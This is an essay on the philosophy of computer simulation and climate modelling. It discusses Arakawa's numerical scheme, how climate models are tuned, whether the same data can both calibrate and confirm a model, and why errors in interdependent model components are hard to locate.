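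Frigg and Reiss imagine a future computer that instantly calculates every state of a system, and say that nobody would feel anything was missing. Humphreys calls this a fantasy, because what scientists can compute in practice shapes what they can know. A weather model that took a million years to run could not forecast anything. Chemists can calculate the energy levels of only the smallest molecules directly from quantum mechanics, so for larger ones they choose approximations based partly on what their computers can handle.

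Humphreys seems right that simulation changes what we can require of a justification, but whether that makes the problem new is less clear. Astronomers relied on radio telescopes whose inner workings many of them could not have explained, and large teams have long divided up work that no member could check alone. Humphreys mentions both parallels and replies that opacity in computing has a different source. That is fair, since a team that divides up a long proof can still collectively check all of it. But he also grants that nothing in philosophy is entirely new.

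### Whether the two questions come apart

Winsberg objects to a different part of the argument because he thinks modellers cannot answer the two questions separately. They usually choose equations as a compromise between describing the target well and being able to compute anything at all, so they seldom have good independent evidence for the equations. For complicated models, convergence tests and other checks on the computation are often inconclusive too. Modellers therefore test the equations and computing methods together, by comparing the output with whatever they know about the target.

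Frigg and Reiss accept this as a description of what modellers do, but reply that the questions are still different and worth asking separately, because a calculation error and a bad modelling assumption need different remedies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Winsberg, arguing that whether a solution is close enough to be useful is a practical question, not a purely mathematical one. This is a little unfair to Frigg and Reiss, who had allowed for practical purposes in setting the standard. A better test of their view is a case in which modellers seem to have stopped trying to solve their equations more exactly and were right to do so. Johannes Lenhard, a philosopher of science, thinks he has found one in the history of meteorology.

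### Arakawa's operator

Norman Phillips, a meteorologist at Princeton, simulated the general circulation of the atmosphere in 1955 and published the results in 1956. Küppers and Lenhard (2006), in *From Hierarchical to Network-like Integration*, describe his model as coarse, with two layers of air and grid cells that each covered more than 200,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Great Britain. Phillips began with air at rest, then added the Sun's heating and the Earth's rotation. The simulated winds settled into patterns much like the real ones, which surprised experts who had thought the atmosphere too complex for so simple a model.

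According to the American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device*, the simulated flow began to look strange after about twenty days, and by day thirty the results were unlike any conditions seen on Earth. Phillips and his colleagues first suspected rounding errors, which modellers knew how to smooth away, but smoothing did not solve the problem. Lilly (2007) recalls in *Non-linear Computational Instability* that mathematicians had largely dealt with the instabilities of linear equations but did not yet understand those of nonlinear ones well.

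Phillips traced the trouble to aliasing, in which a wave too short for the grid shows up as a longer one. The equations for air multiply quantities together, because the wind carries along the air's own motion, and multiplying waves produces shorter waves. For example, a wave that repeats every 2⅔ grid spacings, starting from a crest, has the values 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and −1 at five neighbouring points. Their squares are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In continuous air the squared wave would repeat every 1⅓ spacings, which is too short for the grid to show. On the grid, its values are identical to those of a wave that repeats every 4 spacings. As the computer repeats this error step after step, the false long wave can grow without limit.

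Most modellers looked for better ways to smooth out the errors, but Akio Arakawa, at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for a grid rule that would prevent them from growing without limit. He wanted the rule to keep two totals constant from one step to the next, the wind's kinetic energy and its enstrophy, which is roughly the sum of the squares of the air's local spin.

Burgers' equation, which stood in for gas flow in the earlier discussion of shocks, shows how a grid rule can do this. Take three cells joined in a ring, with speeds of 0, 1 and 2. Rule A slows each cell at a rate equal to its speed times half the difference between its right and left neighbours' speeds. Rule B slows each cell at a rate equal to a quarter of the difference between the squares of those neighbours' speeds. While the flow is smooth, the sum of the squared speeds stays constant in the true solution.

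| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Rate of change of the total of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Rate of change under rule A | 0 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Rate of change under rule B | +0.75 | −1 | +0.25 | −1 |
| One part A to two parts B | +0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |

Rule A creates energy, and rule B destroys it half as fast. The mixture conserves energy for any speeds and any number of cells in the ring, apart from a small error due to the time steps. All three rules have the same order of accuracy, so a programmer who looked only at how fast the error shrinks on finer grids would have no reason to prefer the mixture. In two dimensions, Arakawa's operator similarly conserves both energy and enstrophy by averaging three ways of putting the same term on a grid, none of which conserves both by itself.

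Some of Arakawa's colleagues objected that his model conserved the wind's energy, although in nature friction turns some of it into heat. Arakawa replied that conservation was only a device to make the calculation behave more realistically. *Validation of Simulation* (Küppers and Lenhard, 2005) describes a comparison of his model with two rivals that relied on smoothing. Only Arakawa's showed the irregular, never-repeating behaviour of the real atmosphere outside the tropics. Other centres adopted his scheme, including James Hansen's group at NASA, where it helped the model produce a jet stream with cells up to a thousand kilometres wide.

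### What the case shows about separability

Küppers and Lenhard conclude that imitating the phenomena mattered more than solving the equations. On their account, Arakawa realised that a simulation need not solve the original equations, "not even in the limit" of an infinitely fine grid, provided it is stable and reproduces the atmosphere's patterns. If they are right, the justification for his model did not depend on successful verification.

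This claim is too strong. Arakawa's operator does approach the original term as the grid gets finer. The equations for frictionless two-dimensional flow also conserve both energy and enstrophy, and modellers can add friction as a separate term. His colleagues were right about the air, but the term he rewrote describes only how the wind carries spin from place to place, which conserves both quantities. A mathematician who knew nothing about weather could have recommended his scheme, because it preserves a property of the true solution that other schemes lose.

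Arakawa's operator does show that "close to the true solution" can mean more than one thing. No program can track the true solution of a chaotic system for long, so a modeller has to decide which features of that solution to preserve. A climate modeller will care more about long-run behaviour than about accuracy at each step. Frigg and Reiss can accommodate this because they let the purpose set the standard. The operator therefore makes the two questions harder to separate, but it doesn't show that they are inseparable.

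Verification and validation are harder to separate in other cases. Guermond, Oden and Prudhomme (2004) study simulations of turbulence that compute the large eddies and use a simplified model for the small ones. They show that some of these models also replace equations that may lack a well-behaved solution with equations that have one. The same term then describes the small eddies and makes the computation possible, so a test of that term is hard to classify as validation or verification. The cloud rule is a similar case if modellers adjust its threshold to suit the grid.

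A defender of separability could say that in such cases the rules on the grid are the model. The program would then solve its equations almost by definition, apart from bugs and rounding. This keeps verification distinct from validation, but it moves nearly all the doubt into validation.

Frigg and Reiss concede, in agreement with Winsberg, that simulation makes an old problem arise in a new place, the solving of a model. They recognise it as a version of the problem named after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that a test bears on a group of assumptions together and does not show which of them is false. Suppose someone solves the heat equation for a rod on paper, and a real rod cools faster than her formula predicts. If her algebra is right, the equation must have left something out. If she had used a program, the error might instead come from the grid it used to approximate the equation.

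### A new kind of modelling, or new answers to old questions

Lenhard concludes more broadly that simulation is a new kind of modelling. In *Computer Simulation* (2007), he argues that it develops through cooperation between modelling and experimenting. Modellers run a program, see how it behaves, change it and run it again, so the phenomena influence the model directly. He and Küppers call this second-order modelling, because the program is a model of the original mathematical model. People who work on paper also revise their models when the results look wrong, though they can often tell from a formula what a change will do. The difference is important, but it seems more a matter of degree than Lenhard suggests.

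In *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations*, Imbert (2019) thinks Frigg and Reiss were right to deflate some of the bolder claims, but wrong to infer that there was little new to find. He compares them to a Columbus who decides after a month in America that it holds nothing new because the people there also have two legs.

Imbert mainly argues that an old question can need a new answer. People have solved equations for centuries, but a mathematician who solves a new type of equation has still achieved something. Similarly, scientists have always had to ask how an inquiry might go wrong, but a simulation can go wrong because a stray physical disturbance flips a bit in the hardware, or because an algorithm does not suit a machine that runs many calculations in parallel. Knowing how a paper model fails helps little with these problems. Imbert also gives a more moderate version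 of Humphreys's claim. Science remains "human-centered" because people still design the inquiries and receive the results, but it is not "human-tailored" because its methods no longer have to fit human powers of reasoning.

This seems the most reasonable position because it means novelty must be established case by case. It is a familiar kind of question to ask whether a model's rule for clouds suits a warmer climate. There are also precedents for asking whether anyone can trust a computation that nobody can check in full, but the answers that worked for proofs and telescopes do not automatically apply to simulations.

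### What depends on the answer

If the problems of simulation are those of modelling in general, the usual methods of justification should be enough. A climate scientist could defend HadCM3's 0.44 metres much as a physicist defends a calculation on paper, by arguing for the model's assumptions and comparing their consequences with observations. Numerical analysts would vouch for the arithmetic. This would be less reassuring than it sounds, because Frigg and Reiss say philosophers still lack a worked-out account of what justifies trust in complex models, with or without computers. They want philosophers of simulation and of modelling to develop one together.

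If Humphreys and Winsberg are right, the climate scientist also needs evidence about this particular program on this particular grid, and she has to get it without following the computation. She can see which assumptions made a model solved on paper succeed and ask whether they will still hold, but when a simulation succeeds, she may be unable to rule out that an error in the equations cancelled one in the computation. Every projection of sea level in 2100 extends a simulation to new conditions. Even Frigg and Reiss accept that being unable to rule out such errors makes this much more problematic than extending a model that someone can solve on paper.

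## How climate models are tuned, and what a good fit then shows

Climate modellers know that some of the errors in their models cancel, because their own tuning causes part of the cancellation. After assembling a model, they tune it by adjusting its uncertain numbers, such as the humidity at which clouds form, until the simulated climate resembles the real one in a few chosen respects. Tuning partly explains why climate models reproduce today's climate so well, and it makes that success harder to interpret.

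### Why a model needs tuning

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe, and radiates almost the same amount to space. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air upsets this balance by roughly 4 watts. A model that absorbs 1 per cent too much sunlight is therefore wrong by 2.4 watts, more than half the effect its users want to study. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that each watt of imbalance typically changes a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 degrees. This model would therefore settle 1.2 to 3.6 degrees too warm, even without added carbon dioxide.

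Clouds are the main difficulty in tuning a climate model. Overall they cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but the observed figure is uncertain by several watts. Many of the numbers in a model's cloud formulas don't correspond exactly to anything measurable, so modellers choose values within a plausible range that bring the model's energy budget into balance.

In 2012 Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg described in unusual detail how they tuned their atmospheric model, ECHAM. Hourdin and colleagues reproduce the Hamburg group's list of eight cloud parameters. Two set how quickly surrounding air mixes into rising clouds, one for shallow clouds and one for deep ones. Another sets how much air overshoots the height where a rising cloud stops being buoyant. Two more control how fast cloud water turns into rain, and another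 two describe how evenly liquid or ice is spread through a cloud, which affects how much sunlight it reflects. The last is the speed at which ice crystals fall.

If ice crystals fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds. More sunlight then reaches the ground, but more heat also escapes to space, because high, cold clouds trap heat. If low clouds turn to rain sooner, more sunlight also gets in, but the heat that escapes barely changes, because low clouds are almost as warm as the surface. A modeller whose simulated planet absorbs 237 watts per square metre and emits 240 would therefore do better to adjust the low clouds.

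Modellers usually begin with a model of the atmosphere alone, using observed sea surface temperatures. They run it for several years, compare the energy coming in with the energy going out, change a parameter and run it again. Then they connect it to a simulated ocean and check whether the global temperature settles at a realistic value.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, cites the 2012 paper as showing that different combinations of parameters can give equally plausible models. *Evaluation of Climate Models*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2013 assessment, concludes that the need for tuning may add to the uncertainty. Mauritsen's group found some reassurance in the fact that changing the usual parameters made little difference to how much ECHAM warmed when carbon dioxide doubled, but this was not true of the model's next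 version.

### Flux adjustment

Earlier modellers used a cruder method, called flux adjustment or flux correction, to stop a simulated climate from drifting. When they joined an atmosphere model to an ocean model, the heat supplied by the first often differed from the heat the second needed to keep its surface at the observed temperature. If the ocean model needed 100 watts per square metre at some spot and the atmosphere model supplied only 90, the sea there would cool, ice might form, and the whole climate could drift away from the real one. Modellers prevented this by adding the missing 10 watts per square metre at that spot throughout the run. They made similar corrections to the supply of fresh water.

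The heat added by flux correction had no physical source, so the model did not conserve energy at the sea surface. Modellers had also calculated the correction for today's climate and had no physical reason to expect it to hold in a warmer one. As ocean and atmosphere models improved, more of them stayed stable without the correction, and HadCM3 was among the first. Some models in the international comparison behind the IPCC's 2007 report still used flux correction, but none in the comparison behind its 2013 report did.

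Dropping flux correction did not obviously make models more accurate. *A Caveat Note on Tuning in the Development of Coupled Climate Models* points out that nobody has established whether tuning improves models, or whether flux correction would work better. Both methods can hide an error elsewhere in the model. But a flux adjustment describes only the size of the mismatch it corrects, while a tuned cloud parameter has to describe something clouds could do, and a modeller can check it against observations.

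### What modelling centres say they do

Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014, and 22 said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as a balanced energy budget. When asked about 26 possible targets, 70 per cent of the centres called the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere decisive, and 26 per cent called global average temperature decisive. The centres adjusted cloud parameters most often.

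Respondents disagreed most about whether to use twentieth-century warming as a tuning target. About 35 per cent rated it a very important or decisive target, while 30 per cent said they would not consider it at all during development. Those who leave it out want to keep it as an independent test, but this may be hard because every climate modeller already knows how much the world has warmed. A team can tune to the record without changing a parameter, for instance by leaving it alone once the match looks good.

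Readers of climate papers often could not tell how a centre had tuned its model. The model comparison for the 2013 report did not require centres to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as tinkering that did not belong in a scientific paper, and that some may have feared giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. The researchers who answered a survey on tuning had come to a workshop on the subject, so they were probably more open about it than was usual.

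### Tuning a model to past warming

The Hamburg group later reported the most explicit case in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner 2020). In 2013, their colleagues corrected several programming errors in ECHAM. The corrections roughly doubled the model's climate sensitivity, which is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes, from 3.5 degrees to about 7. In the corrected model, low clouds over tropical seas disappeared quickly as the water warmed, which let in more sunlight and caused more warming.

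The previous version of the model had warmed more than the real world during the twentieth century, so the new one was bound to do worse. The group did not want to reintroduce the errors it had corrected. It decided instead to lower the model's climate sensitivity to about 3 degrees, and discussed rejecting any version with a sensitivity above 4.

Measuring sensitivity in the full model takes weeks or months because the simulated ocean adjusts slowly, so the group used a shortcut that gave an answer overnight. They ran the atmosphere alone for about ten years, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 degrees warmer everywhere, and calculated how much more energy the planet lost per degree of warming. A planet that loses less extra energy per degree has to warm further before it again loses as much energy as it absorbs. The corrected model lost about half as much extra energy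 per degree as the old one, so its sensitivity was about twice as high.

The most effective remedy was to increase the rate at which surrounding air mixes into shallow clouds. More moisture then stayed at the height where clouds could form in a warmer climate, offsetting some of the cloud loss lower down. But the sensitivity later gradually rose again to nearly 5 degrees, and settings that lowered it tended to make Arctic sea ice too thin or give tropical land too little rain. After many more trials, the group found a compromise with a sensitivity of about 2.8 degrees. The average of 100 simulations of the period since 1850 followed the observed warming very closely.

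Mauritsen and Roeckner call a reasonable match to past warming a necessary but insufficient test of a model used for projections, and they do not present this match as evidence that the model is right. Two earlier international comparisons included fewer high-sensitivity models than one would expect if development choices varied at random. There may have been too few models to draw a conclusion, but Mauritsen and Roeckner think it possible that other teams discarded sensitive models, as they had done themselves. Such selection could also help explain why other models match past warming.

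### Different routes to the same warming

A model can also match past warming with the wrong sensitivity if another error offsets it. Burning coal and oil releases carbon dioxide, but also sulphur and soot, which form tiny airborne particles called aerosols. Most aerosols cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds, but scientists are much less sure of the size of this cooling than of the warming from greenhouse gases. In *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, Kiehl (2007) found that the total human forcing, or change in the energy balance, differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, mainly because the aerosol forcing differed by a factor of three. Models with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller total forcing.

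Warming roughly equals the total forcing divided by the energy the planet sheds for each degree of warming, counting both the extra heat lost to space and the heat that sinks into the deep ocean. The two imaginary models below have values within the ranges of real models. Forcing is in watts per square metre.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse forcing so far | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Aerosol forcing so far | −0.6 | −1.4 |
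| Energy shed per degree | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Warming so far | 0.8 degrees | 0.8 degrees |
| Warming once greenhouse forcing reaches 6 | 2.2 degrees | 3.1 degrees |

We cannot tell the models apart from the temperature record, even though model B will eventually warm by 0.9 degrees more. If cleaner air also reduces the aerosol cooling, the gap will be wider. The heated rod with two errors posed the same problem, but the rod could be put in a vacuum to measure one effect alone, and nobody can do the equivalent with the climate.

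Kiehl's finding does not show that anyone deliberately set the aerosols to fit. Hourdin and colleagues say it could point to tuning, intended or not, but that other explanations exist and the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models. Errors in sensitivity and aerosol forcing can also cancel only to a limited extent. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer model to ask what would have happened if they had kept the sensitivity at 7 degrees. With their original aerosol forcing, the model warmed about half a degree too much. When they more than doubled the aerosol cooling, the total warming was about right, but the model was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse warming kept rising, so one cannot offset the other in every decade. The shape of the temperature curve is therefore a better test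 than the total warming.

Some uses of the models also depend less on the total warming they simulate. The IPCC (2007) explains that studies looking for human influence on the climate scale each simulated pattern of change up or down until the patterns together best match the observations. Too much forcing or too high a sensitivity in a model should therefore not affect the result, as long as the pattern is right. Compensating errors matter much more for projections of how far temperatures will rise.

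### Whether the same data can tune and confirm

Many scientists would say that a model's match to the data used to tune it doesn't count as evidence for the model. The IPCC's 2007 report states this as a rule, and its 2013 report adds that quantities closely related to the tuned ones provide only weak tests. Using the same data to tune and to test a model is called double counting. Projections published before the warming happened avoid this problem, but few are old enough to check.

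The philosophers Steele and Werndl argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013) that the rule against using the same evidence to tune and confirm a model is mistaken. On a Bayesian view, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. That comparison can still be made when the same evidence was used to set a parameter.

Werndl's talk *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation* starts from two rivals, the straight line y = mt and the curve y = nt². To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher measures y at times 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2, 4 and 6, with typical errors of about 1. Before measuring, she thought the line and the curve equally likely, and allowed three equally likely settings for each. The last column gives the probability of her data under each setting, as a fraction of what it would be for a perfect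 fit.

| Model | Setting | Predicted values | Relative probability of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | m = 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.001 |
| Line | m = 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 |
| Line | m = 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 0.001 |
| Curve | n = 0.5 | 0.5, 2, 4.5 | 0.014 |
| Curve | n = 0.75 | 0.75, 3, 6.75 | 0.210 |
| Curve | n = 1 | 1, 4, 9 | 0.007 |

She uses the data to tune both models, which gives m = 2 for the line and n = 0.75 for the curve. The same data also favour the line model as a whole over the curve. Averaged over each model's settings, the relative probability of the data is 0.33 under the line and 0.08 under the curve, so her confidence in the line should rise from 50 per cent to about 81. It would be strange to ignore this evidence just because she also used the data to find m.

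A hypothetical third model shows why the averaging matters. It has a thousand equally likely settings, one of which fits perfectly while the rest fail completely. Its best version is as good as the best line, but its average is only 0.001, so the data count heavily against it. Matching what happened is weak evidence for a model that could have matched almost anything. The IPCC made a similar point in 2007, when it said that tuning is justified only if a model has fewer adjustable parameters than there are independent observations to test it, and if those parameters stay within the ranges that observations allow. It believed that most models met the first condition, but knew of no study that had formally checked.

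Mathias Frisch, another philosopher of science, replied to Steele and Werndl in 2015 by defending what he calls weak predictivism. He holds that in some cases, including tuning, successful predictions confirm a model more strongly than a fit to data its makers already had. This is compatible with the Bayesian arithmetic, because the person with the two curves had listed every setting and its probability before she saw the data. No one can do that for a climate model, whose makers also choose among cloud schemes, drop versions that look wrong and stop when they are satisfied. They do not know how many of the models they might have built would have matched the record. If the Hamburg group had not reached 3 degrees by changing how clouds mix with the air, they would presumably have tried something else, so they were likely to succeed whether or not the clouds were right. Modellers cannot keep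 adjusting a model in this way to match data they do not yet have.

Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims of confirmation are often unwarranted in climate science, but for different reasons. The data may favour the line over the curve when both are wrong. To say how probable the line itself is, one would have to consider every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Past data may also have little bearing on a different future. These are good points, but a climate scientist who accepts them will in practice be about as cautious as one who followed the old rule.

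*The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) shows that classical hypothesis tests, which are not Bayesian, can also use the same data to calibrate a model and to confirm it. Cross-validation, however, preserves part of the rule. The modeller hides some of the data, tunes the model to the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden part, then repeats this with a different part hidden. If the last measurement in the example is hidden, the line still gets m = 2 and correctly predicts 6, but the curve gets n = 1.06 and predicts 9.5. Every measurement is used for both tuning and testing, but never in the same round. Cross-validation is less useful for past warming, because the decades are not independent and the whole record covers only one planet.

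A fit achieved by tuning is evidence for a model when the tuning could easily have failed. Many climate models produce a second band of heavy rain in the Pacific, south of the equator, that is usually absent in reality, and tuning has not removed it. If a new model avoided this false band with plausible settings, that would count in its favour, even if its developers had tuned it for that purpose. A fit that needs implausible settings counts against a model. An American model, GFDL CM3, warmed too little over the twentieth century because the effect of aerosols on its clouds cooled the climate strongly. Hourdin and colleagues report that its developers could make the warming more realistic only by letting cloud droplets turn into rain at smaller sizes than observations support.

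### Automatic calibration and weekly forecasts

Most centres have tuned their models largely by hand, a parameter or two at a time. Automatic methods change many parameters together and search for the combination with the smallest total error. Somebody still has to decide how much a degree of error in temperature should count against an error in rainfall, but with these methods they have to write the decision down. To save computing time, statisticians often build an emulator, a fast statistical model that is fitted to a limited number of climate model runs and predicts the results of other settings. One group built an emulator for HadCM3 from only 16 runs of the model itself, together with many runs of a faster, coarser version.

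An automatic search can also find settings that give the right answer for the wrong reasons, and it lacks an expert's ability to notice that a cloud looks odd. Hourdin and colleagues describe an alternative called history matching, which rules out settings instead of searching for a single best one. The range of settings that remain shows how loosely the data constrain the choice. *RealClimate* has similarly urged centres to publish several tunings of the same model, so that users can see how much the projections depend on the tuning.

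Better tests of a model may help more than better searches for parameter values. After a model has run for several simulated decades, its clouds, winds and ocean have all affected one another, and an error in one may have offset an error in another. If the run starts from observed weather, some errors appear within days, before the slower parts of the climate respond. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of CliMA, a climate model that combines physical equations with components learned from data, took advantage of this. They tested its atmosphere in runs of about 40 days or less and entered a public contest in which teams submit weekly forecasts for three and four weeks ahead.

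The forecasts exposed three kinds of error. The winds in the stratosphere were wrong, so the developers changed how the model treats its upper boundary. Polar temperatures and pressures were wrong because the runs had started with a uniform freezing condition instead of a map of the actual sea ice. The treatment of gravity waves, which carry momentum upwards when air flows over mountains or storms, distorted surface pressure within a week. Many of the changes also improved later versions of the full climate model, which suggests that the developers had found real faults rather than merely tuned the model to the contest.

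Weekly forecasts are too noisy to calibrate every part of a climate model. Beucler and colleagues say these forecasts can provide useful information about smooth quantities such as air pressure, but not enough to learn fields such as rainfall fully. A 40-day run also cannot test how the deep ocean takes up heat over a century. Modellers still have to test this with long simulations, which give errors plenty of time to cancel out.

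## Ad hoc fixes and the difficulty of locating errors in climate models

Tuning changes numbers that a climate model already contains. When tuning is not enough, a programmer may add a kludge, a fix that makes the whole program behave better although nobody has a principled reason for it. The philosopher Andy Clark called a kludge "something functional but somehow messy and unsatisfying". Mathematical arguments support artificial viscosity and Arakawa's operator, so neither is a kludge, though both may look like one. The only support for a kludge is that it improves the current model's results on the measures its developers use.

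Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that climate models face a severe form of Duhem's problem, or confirmational holism, in which tests can assess a model only as a whole, not part by part. They think this makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to gain "analytic understanding" of the models, which means being able to tell how much each part contributes to a model's successes and failures.

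### How the parts become entangled

Engineers usually manage complexity by building systems from modules. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard 2016) retells Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Tempus adds one part at a time, and whenever the telephone interrupts him, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds units of ten parts and then joins the units, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is working on. Modules also make testing easier. The engineer who stretched strips of steel before crashing a whole car assumed that what she learned about the strips would still hold inside the car.

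A climate model has modules for the atmosphere, the ocean, clouds and so on, but they affect one another while the model runs. The cloud rule changes how much sunlight reaches the soil. The soil then gives off more or less moisture, which changes the humidity that the cloud rule receives at the next time step. Nobody can predict what the whole model will do by running the parts separately and combining their results. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy" modularity.

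The parts also depend on one another because of how they are developed. Modellers test a new cloud rule inside the existing model and keep the settings that make the whole model perform well. If the ocean component is too cold, the best cloud settings may let in too much sunlight. As Lenhard puts it, tuning is a local activity aimed at global behaviour, so errors, gaps and bugs come to compensate for one another.

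Over the years, developers build new parts that rely on the old ones, kludges included, and the old parts become hard to replace. Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Easterbrook gives an example from ECHAM, the Hamburg model. Its land surface was built into the atmosphere code, partly because the original atmosphere model had no plants and treated the soil as a boundary. Developers later moved much of this code into a separate vegetation model, but it still shares some of the atmosphere's data-handling code. Programmers can therefore partly undo entrenchment, and some centres have rewritten large sections of their models.

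If this is right, a model's success or failure does not show which of its parts are correct and which are at fault. Lenhard and Winsberg also defend what they call convergence skepticism. According to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020), they expect different models to keep making different predictions for the foreseeable future, and think policymakers should accept this instead of waiting for a single answer. The reasoning is that if each centre has adjusted the parts of its model to compensate for one another's faults, a cloud rule that improves one model may make another worse, so the centres cannot reach a common design simply by copying the best parts.

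### A correction that makes the fit worse

Suppose a region of ocean receives 300 watts of sunlight per square metre. Clouds cover half of it and reflect 40 per cent of the light that falls on them, so they reflect an average of 60 watts per square metre over the region. A model of the region has too little cloud, but its clouds are too bright, and the two errors cancel.

| | Cloud cover used in the sunlight calculation | Share of light that clouds reflect | Reflected sunlight |
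|---|---|---|---|
| Real region | 50% | 40% | 60 |
| Original model | 40% | 50% | 60 |
| Correct cover formula | 50% | 50% | 75 |
| Same, with a kludge | 40% | 50% | 60 |
| Correct brightness added, kludge kept | 40% | 40% | 48 |
| Correct brightness added, kludge removed | 50% | 40% | 60 |

One team replaces the cover formula with a correct one, and the model gets worse by 15 watts. The team has a deadline, so it adds a line of code that subtracts ten percentage points from the cloud cover before the program calculates the sunlight. This makes the fit perfect again. Years later, another team writes a correct formula for the clouds' brightness, and the model gets worse by 12 watts. Unless somebody remembers the subtraction, the team will probably blame its own formula and throw it away.

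The kludge would cause an error in a warmer climate. If the real cloud cover fell from 50 to 40 per cent, the clouds would reflect 12 watts less. The version with the kludge would use 30 per cent instead of 40, and its clouds would reflect 15 watts less, exaggerating the extra sunlight by a quarter. Modellers want separate data on the parts because measurements of cloud cover and brightness could have revealed this error, while today's measurements of reflected sunlight could not.

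### Errors that scientists have traced

Lenhard and Winsberg also had some evidence from the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP). From 1990, participating centres each ran their own atmosphere model with the same observed sea temperatures. The organisers hoped to explain the models' errors as well as list them. O'Loughlin's *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (2023) recounts Lenhard and Winsberg's claim that AMIP largely postponed this goal and that later projects almost dropped it.

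O'Loughlin thinks this record is better than they suggest. AMIP led to 26 diagnostic subprojects, and several found sources of error. In one, Peter Gleckler and colleagues calculated how much heat the ocean would have to carry in 15 of the models to keep its surface at the observed temperatures. In some models the heat would have had to flow north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The researchers suspected the clouds, because earlier work had shown that models disagreed about how clouds affect sunlight and heat. When they repeated the calculation with observed cloud effects in place of the models' own, the heat flowed south. The result supports their diagnosis because it could easily have turned out otherwise. But it links the error only to clouds in general, and the researchers did not examine each model's cloud formulas.

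A team that works on its own model can go further in locating an error. Scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that the surface in their model became too warm when they gave it new emissions data. They ran the model nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was the parts that produce clouds, since clouds form around airborne particles.

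Comparing a few well-understood models can also show precisely why their results differ. In 2014 Giovanni Pitari and colleagues compared four models of the effects of spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. Three included chemical reactions on the surface of the resulting droplets, and the fourth did not. The researchers could explain from the chemistry why the fourth model lacked a limit on ozone loss above about 20 kilometres, and why its polar air cooled more than the other models' did.

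Other diagnoses are less clear, and expert guesses about which part of a model is to blame can evidently be wrong. Another AMIP study looked at four models that were developed from the same code. Three of them shared a formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air, but did not make similar errors, as one might expect them to. Differences in how the models treated land and radiation apparently mattered more.

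O'Loughlin objects that Lenhard and Winsberg admit some errors were traced, which contradicts the claim that tracing is impossible. This is a good objection to that claim, but not to the weaker claim that tracing is "extremely difficult". He also says it is unclear what would count as knowing "the extent" to which a part contributes to an error. The cloud example shows why. If a model has 60 per cent cover and its clouds reflect 50 per cent, it reflects 30 watts too much. Correcting the cover first removes 15 watts of the error, but correcting the brightness first removes 18 and leaves only 12 for the cover. The cover's share of the error is 50 per cent or 40 per cent, depending on the order, and no further research would settle which figure is right. In either order, both parts are wrong and each contributes a good deal to the error.

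### Why a new generation of models warmed more

Around 2019, centres began to release results for the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), which compares models that join an atmosphere to an ocean. Many of the new models had a higher climate sensitivity than their predecessors. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020) looked for the reasons in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, which compared 27 of the new models with 28 from the previous phase. The range of sensitivities had widened from 2.1–4.7 degrees to 1.8–5.6, and the average had risen from 3.3 to 3.9. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), so some of it may be chance.

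Zelinka and colleagues used runs in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples and then stays constant for 150 years. At first the planet absorbs more energy than it emits, and the imbalance shrinks as the planet warms. Suppose the imbalance starts at 7 watts per square metre and falls by 1 watt per square metre for each degree of warming. It will reach zero after 7 degrees. Quadrupling is two doublings, so the sensitivity to one doubling is half of that, 3.5 degrees. A straight line fitted to each model's yearly imbalance against its warming gives the forcing, from where the line starts, and the overall feedback, from its slope.

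To find out how much forcing and feedback had each raised the average, the researchers gave the older models the newer models' average forcing, changing nothing else. They then gave the newer models the older models' average forcing and averaged the two results. Forcing accounted for 0.11 degrees of the 0.55-degree increase, and feedback, tested the same way, accounted for 0.33 degrees. The rest came from how forcing and feedback varied together across the models.

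Zelinka and colleagues then split up the feedback using radiative kernels, which show how much a small change in temperature, water vapour or surface reflectivity alters the energy leaving the planet. They multiplied these amounts by the changes in each run. For clouds, they took the change in the clouds' effect on radiation and corrected it for the other influences. Only the cloud feedback was noticeably stronger on average in the newer models. Further calculations pointed to low clouds outside the tropics, which shrank more and gained less water in the newer models as the planet warmed. Clouds outside the tropics contributed about 0.4 degrees of warming in the newer models and 0.1 in the older ones.

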